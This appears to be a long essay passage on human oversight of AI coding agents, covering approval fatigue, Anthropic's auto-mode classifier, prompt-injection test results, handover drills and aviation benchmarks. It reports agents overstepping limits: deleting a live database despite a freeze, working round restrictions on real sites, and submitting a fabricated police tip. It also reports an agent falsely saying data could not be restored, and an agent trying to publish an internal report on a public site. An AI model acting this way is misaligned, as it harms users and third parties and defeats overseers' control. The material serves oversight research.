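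Anthropic argues from these patterns against laws that would make people approve every action, and would rather ask whether a person is in a position to intervene when it matters. Being in that position may not be enough. The drivers on Volvo's test track were in a position to intervene and some still hit the obstacle, and a software agent can delete a database in less time than a driver needs to steer round an obstacle.

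### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks before each action gives the user the most authority in principle, but people approve nearly everything. The approval rate was 93% in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would also have a high approval rate, and the rate matters less than whether people refuse the right prompts.

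Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 100 commands a day, one of them harmful, and the user refuses 7%. If the user refuses at random, the harmful command has a 93% chance of being approved. A user who catches every harmful command could also refuse 7%, by rejecting the harmful one and six harmless ones. Judging safety therefore requires measuring how often the harmful command is among those refused, because the refusal rate alone can't distinguish these two users.

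Anthropic had a research vendor measure how often people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), however long the session had lasted.

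Over 20 working days, the invented user would face 20 harmful commands and 1,980 harmless ones:

| Who decides | Harmful commands approved | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| A user who refuses 7% at random | 18.6 | 139 |
| A user who refuses 7% and catches 13.6% of harmful commands | 17.3 | 137 |
| A user who refuses 7% and catches every harmful command | 0 | 120 |
| Auto mode, at its rate in the experiment | 2.2 | 8 |

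The last figure assumes that auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic measured in March on its own employees' work. In real use, harmful commands are surely much rarer than one in a hundred, which probably makes a human reviewer even less likely to catch them.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, and someone about to lose their own database might read more carefully. But behaviour outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some time bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users pushed back more on larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may have been about taste, not danger, but they show that people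 were reading the plans. Asking the engineer a few large questions looks like a better use of their attention than asking a hundred small ones. For the billing repair, that could mean asking them to approve one plan and one list of refunds.

### What the second model misses

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but he thinks it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. An earlier test used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

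When Anthropic examined the misses, it found that the second model had usually identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change awaiting review), and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated an earlier approval as covering a similar action later. A subagent told that "the user agreed" has the same problem, and the second model is no better able to ask the user what they meant.

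The orchestrator's instructions look like the user's own to a subagent, so auto mode checks each job before the orchestrator assigns it, while it is still clear that an agent chose the job. Auto mode checks the subagent's actions again when the result comes back. The first check can block the job, but the second only adds a warning because the work is already done.

Evidence from ordinary use is less clean than the experiment. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also tested whether planted instructions could make the agents do harm:

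| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, bypass | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

With Claude, the model itself provided nearly all the protection, so the second model could add almost nothing. In Codex, changing the mode cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still tells people to review the agent's actions themselves.

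### Two deletions

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He described on X how the agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

Lemkin had authority throughout, while the agent had control. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, so the database was not set to refuse changes, and Lemkin got no warning before the deletion. Afterwards he had a false report about the state of his system. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate the development and live databases automatically, which would help more than a firmer instruction.

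The second case comes from an internal log of incidents that Anthropic described in March 2026. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Here the user had authority over their own copies, but not necessarily over branches that colleagues were using. The agent had control, and could have shown the user a list of the matching branches before deleting anything, but didn't. A general request for permission to run a deletion command might not have helped, because the user did want something deleted. The prompt would have had to say which branches would be deleted and where.

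### Working round a restriction

An agent can also do damage on systems that its user has no authority over at all. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and servers:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
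- It got round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified the agencies. According to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), in most of the cases Claude could not finish the task as given and worked round the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The tasks were ordinary ones, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms.

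The best-known case fits that description least well, because the model did not have to work around any restriction. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

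During a test, an Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had authority over the test and the model controlled the browser, but neither had any right to put invented evidence into a police system. An alert telling Anthropic's staff that a test had just written to a real site would have mattered most. Without one, the tip went unreported for two months, a delay that the police criticised in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police had already marked the tip as spam.

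The frequency of such actions is unknown. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts that staff reviewed. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring works reliably. It thinks clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of the failures. But it also thinks vague tasks come up every day in real use, so it relies on several layers of protection.

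An agent's persistence is a particular problem for auto mode. After auto mode blocks an action, the agent is supposed to continue by a safer route, so it must distinguish a safer route from a way round the block. Claude failed to do this in most of the October cases. In one incident inside the company, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode caught the attempt. The limit of three blocks in a row is meant for repeated attempts that look different each time.

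### Stopping an agent halfway

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He reasoned that companies give models sensitive data and important work but cannot trace a model's behaviour to its training. In his view, they should therefore treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence, and keep the controls outside the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules ask the model to cooperate with a shutdown, but the control Nadella proposes would have to work without that cooperation.

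A manual stop works only if someone is there to use it. A user at the keyboard can interrupt Claude Code at any time, but people adopt these tools so that they can leave. The vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who opens three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. Unattended work also needs an automatic stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for the company's own evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

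Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. In another incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs in about two thousand places on a computing cluster and queue deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If auto mode had let them through, a person who then stopped Claude would also have had to empty the queue, because the cluster would have carried out the deletions even with no agent running.

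Subagents raise the same difficulty. If the engineer stops the coding agent but the database subagent runs as a separate program, the refunds may continue. The tool must pass the stop to every subagent and refuse to start new ones. The engineer also needs a way to cut off a subagent that never receives the stop, such as withdrawing its credential or taking the next numbered token. A delegation budget limits how much the subagent can do before it is cut off.

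Then someone has to find out where the work stood. Suppose the subagent has 200 refunds to make, and the stop arrives just after it has sent the 80th to the bank:

| Refunds | State | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| 1–79 | The bank has confirmed them | Nothing |
| 80 | Sent, no answer yet | Ask the bank before doing anything |
| 81–200 | Not sent | Resume or cancel |

The engineer can draw up this table only if the subagent recorded each refund before sending it and the answer afterwards. If it recorded only the answers, refund 80 would look the same as refund 81, and whoever finished the job would pay that customer twice. Corrections inside the database are easier because the subagent can group them in a transaction, which the database undoes as a whole if it doesn't finish. The bank can't undo a refund this way once the money has left. Like an incoming incident commander, whoever resumes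 the repair needs this account of the work first, and the false report that Lemkin received is a reason to check it against the bank's records.

### Whose name goes on the change

Someone has to answer for the repair once it is finished. Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code, stores two names with every change: the author, who wrote it, and the committer, who entered it into the project's history. This suits projects where one person writes a change and another applies it, and it could also suit agents, with the coding agent as author and the engineer as committer. But an agent that works with the engineer's settings will normally put the engineer's name in both fields. Git also accepts any names it is given, unless the project requires cryptographic signatures. The two fields resemble the two entries in a delegation token, except that no server verifies them.

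Every contributor to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants forbids agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the tool and the model.

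This settles who answers for a bad patch and gives that person a reason to read it, but it can't establish that they did. Someone who approves 97% of prompts by habit can add a line of text by habit too, so many teams want a second person to review the patch. When GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, introduced its own coding agent, it decided that if a project requires an approving review, approval from the person who asked the agent for the change does not count. That person chose the task and may have steered the work, so they are closer to an author than to an independent reviewer.

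A second model may not fully replace the second person. Constantin reports that one of Nadella's principles is that no model should check its own work. Auto mode only partly satisfies this, because the model that judges is a separate copy of Claude, which never sees the first copy's arguments but may share its blind spots. Nadella also wants audits that do not depend on the model under review.

Human reviewers reject some of the agents' work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had created with Claude Code in open-source projects. Maintainers accepted, or merged, 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar requests that people had written without it. Just over half of the merged Claude Code requests went in without further changes. These rates do not show how carefully anyone read the code, or how often the person who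 merged a change had also asked for it.

The amount of code to review is growing. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests than others, though busier developers may be more likely to choose it. If a team produced 25% more changes and spent the same hours reviewing them, each change would get 20% less review time. Kai uses auto mode for all his own coding, but he approves each action himself when the work touches other teams, such as when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf.

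## Testing the arrangement

A company needs a log of who had control and when, because a reviewer cannot tell from a finished patch whether two agents were changing the database at once or nobody was. The company can then stage handovers and count how many go wrong.

### Five lines from the billing log

Suppose one subagent hands the refunds to another, and the engineer later steps in. The second subagent may read records, correct them, and send refunds, but it may not delete anything.

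| Line | Time | Party | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:00 | First subagent | Gives up control |
| 2 | 14:00:20 | Second subagent | Takes control; received no list of unanswered refunds |
| 3 | 14:02:10 | Second subagent | Deletes invoice 512 |
| 4 | 14:02:40 | Engineer | Takes control to prevent the deletion of invoice 512 |
| 5 | 14:02:52 | Second subagent | Stops |

These five lines contain one example of each failure worth counting:

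| Measure | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time with no holder | Line 1 to line 2 | 20 seconds |
| Time with two holders | Line 4 to line 5 | 12 seconds |
| Handovers accepted without the needed information | Line 2 | One |
| Overrides that came too late | Line 4 against line 3 | One, by 30 seconds |
| Actions outside scope | Line 3 against the subagent's permissions | One |

The first two results depend on separate log entries for when one party's control ends and when the next party's begins. A log that records only who took control would hide both the gap and the overlap. The database or the gateway should write the entries where possible, because an agent can be wrong about having stopped.

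The other three need something to compare the log with. The company has to decide beforehand what a new holder must receive, and record each party's scope. To judge whether an override was late, it must also know when the action became irreversible. If the database could still undo the deletion at 14:02:40, the engineer's override was in time.

A count of zero can mislead. A team that never hands anything over will score perfectly on the first three measures, so each count should appear alongside the total number of handovers or actions. An engineer who never looks at the agent's work will never override it late, so somebody should also search the log for harmful actions that nobody tried to stop.

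The log can show that the second subagent received the list of refunds, but not that it used the list properly. Some of the 1,039 tasks in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) require a model to find evidence that earlier work left in a code repository, while others require it to continue from decisions and actions already taken. The models that did best on one kind of task were not the best on the other. The company should therefore check whether the second subagent paid anyone twice, even when line 2 looks complete.

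### What 300 clean handovers show

Serious failures may be too rare to appear in a few weeks of ordinary logs, so a tester can run a handover drill, which means causing a handover at a chosen moment and checking the result. For the billing repair, the tester could connect the agents to a copy of the database and a simulated bank, cut off the first subagent partway through, and count the refunds that the second one misses or repeats.

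Suppose that n drills all succeed, and let p be the true failure rate. If the drills are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no major blood vessel injuries. The true injury rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

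By the same rule, 300 clean handovers show a failure rate below about 1%, and 30 show only that it is below about 10%. Even 1% may be too high, since a company with 50 handovers a day could have a failure every two days. If one of n drills fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 475 drills in total, with no second failure, to bring it back under 1%.

The drills must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same scenario usually aren't. Suppose the 300 drills are ten scenarios run 30 times each, and the scenario alone determines the outcome. The team then has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%. The team therefore learns more from new scenarios than from further repeats.

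### Drills that people expect

Airlines have run handover drills on a large scale. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of ICAO's medical manual, describes a 1984 study of more than 1,300 simulated cases in which one pilot became subtly incapacitated at a critical point in the flight. The other pilot had to notice and take over. About 800 cases involved no other major failure, and only one in 400 of these ended in a simulator crash.

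ICAO assumes that one in 100 incapacitations during a critical part of a real flight would end in a fatal accident. This is higher than the simulator's rate of one in 400 because the crews in the simulator could anticipate the test. *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* (Evans, 2009) also presents the one in 100 figure as an assumption. ICAO counts a tenth of a typical flight as critical, so a second pilot makes a fatal accident from incapacitation 1,000 times less likely. On this basis, many regulators accept pilots whose yearly risk of incapacitation is up to 1%. Using the simulator's rate would have put the limit at about 4%.

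ICAO's allowance may be too small. A crash rate of one in 400 implies about two crashes in 800 drills, and the 95% upper bound on the rate given that result is 0.8%. The allowance therefore leaves little room for the effect of surprise, which later experiments found to be large.

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports on a study in which Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they had in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways.

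Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put 20 pilots through the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Before the surprise stall, the researchers told the pilots that they were starting a different experiment, on disorientation. With a warning, the pilots made their first control input after 2.0 seconds on average, and 16 of them began the recovery correctly, by pushing the nose down before making any other large input. Without a warning, they took 4.1 seconds, and only 6 began correctly.

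Surprise may not explain the whole delay, because the researchers had also drawn the pilots' eyes away from the instruments by asking them to rate their motion sickness. All the pilots recovered the aircraft, but they had practised stalls shortly beforehand, which a pilot on an ordinary flight would not have done.

A scheduled drill of the billing handover could mislead in the same way, because an engineer who knows a takeover is coming will have the list of refunds open. The tester should vary the day and the type of failure, and sometimes cut off the first subagent after it has sent a refund but before the bank has answered.

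### A language model as pilot monitoring

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle emergencies in a simulated cockpit. The model is the pilot monitoring and operates the aircraft's systems, while a simulated captain keeps control of the flight path. The 73 tasks cover two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180, and include restarting an engine, putting out an electrical fire and lowering the landing gear by the emergency method.

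The model has to recall the emergency procedure, because the test doesn't supply the text. It can read instruments and set switches, and it decides when it has finished. A run succeeds only if the model achieves every goal and never breaks a safety rule. The test has 259 such rules, taken from the aircraft's handbooks. After an electrical fire, for example, the model must keep the cabin vents closed until the fire is out. If it opens them too early, the run fails even if it closes them again.

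Each of the 12 models attempted every task three times:

| Model | Successful runs | Runs with no safety violation | Tasks with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% |
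| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.2% | 85.8% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 81.3% | 11.0% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 77.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.7% | 84.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

Stronger models have appeared since, so the kinds of failure matter more than the ranking. In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals but missed other steps. Only 20 failed solely because of a safety violation. Many omissions were inconsistent between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol performed 88% of its missed steps in another run of the same task.

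Other failures came from reasoning that sounds sensible but is wrong for the aircraft. To starve an engine fire of oxygen, three models closed a flap that lets cooling air through the engine, although the Piper's handbook calls for opening it. Knowledge of aviation did not guarantee success. Six of the models answered 74% to 89% of multiple-choice questions on aviation correctly, but succeeded in only 12% to 59% of their cockpit runs.

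The results also show why repeating a scenario is a poor substitute for testing new ones. If all GPT-5.6 Sol's runs were independent and had the same 72.6% chance of success, it would succeed three times in a row on 38% of tasks. It did so on 53%, because some tasks were reliably easy for it and others were reliably hard.

### AI controllers graded as trainees

Air traffic control already has a test for human trainees that can be adapted for AI agents. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted a five-month basic course at NATS, which trains British controllers, to test two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors wrote a report on each run,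 and a certified assessor gave the final grades.

| Agent and date | Graded satisfactory | Graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

A trainee must be satisfactory in every competency, so neither agent passed. Both failed on safety, although the assessors recorded no case of aircraft getting too close in their comments on either agent. The course also requires aircraft to be set up so that they stay apart even if the controller issues no further instructions. This standard is also useful for handovers, because a sector run this way would stay safe during a short gap with nobody in control.

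Human grading is also uncertain. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs, some performed by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors' scores agreed moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.59), and just as well for the agents' runs as for the trainees'.

The satisfactory grades for coordination show that an agent can keep to an agreement, but not that it can negotiate one with another controller. Neighbouring controllers agree where and at what height an aircraft will pass from one to the other. In the test, the software set these agreements in advance, and the assessors graded whether the aircraft left as agreed. The researchers left out resolving conflicts with neighbouring sectors, radar handovers to other agencies, spoken coordination, radio communication skills, and "human factors", which include a trainee's resilience after mistakes.

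### Changing who is in charge midway

Neither test changes who is in charge partway through. In *AeroCopilotBench*, the captain gives one opening instruction and never intervenes, and the model may not ask questions. In the air traffic exercises, the agent controls the sector from start to finish. The tests can reveal unsafe or forbidden actions, but not a gap or overlap in control, or a late override.

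Some newer tests do change who does the work. *AgentBaton* (2026) replayed one model's work up to 30% or 75% of the way through a task and then let another model continue. When a more capable model took over from a cheaper one, leaving it a log file generally worked at least as well as putting the earlier work into its context. When the cheaper model took over, the better method depended on the model and the timing of the handover. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes a game in which one person passes unfinished errands to another but can't talk to them, and some of the necessary information is available only through what the first person saw. These designs test whether work can continue after a handover, but they don't specify who may overrule whom.

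An experiment in STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for studying shifts of control, comes closer to testing this arrangement. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) had participants fly a fighter on a mission with ground targets, mid-air refuelling and missiles to avoid. Each participant flew twice in each of three modes. They had no help in the first mode and could switch on a simple autopilot in the second. In the third, called dynamic, an AI system recommended taking over the altitude and heading, and the participant could accept or refuse.

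| Average | No help | Autopilot | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

These figures suggest that control can move during a demanding mission without spoiling it, but the evidence is weak. Paul and colleagues don't report the number of participants or any significance tests. They list the flights in the same order in both rounds, with the dynamic mode last, so practice may account for some of its advantage. The AI system could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, so the gain may come from better automation rather than the way control moved.

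The study also measured the mission, not the handovers. Paul and colleagues name transition warnings and the percentage of takeovers as possible further measures. In the dynamic mode, the participant always decides whether the AI system takes over, and so keeps command even when the AI system has control.

A fuller test could use the same missions and add a second pilot who takes command at an unannounced moment, sometimes just after the AI system has taken the controls. The log would record whether both pilots gave orders, whether the AI system obeyed the wrong pilot, and how long the new commander took to override a bad manoeuvre. With two handovers of command on each of six flights, 25 participants would produce 300 handovers, though those by the same person would not be fully independent.
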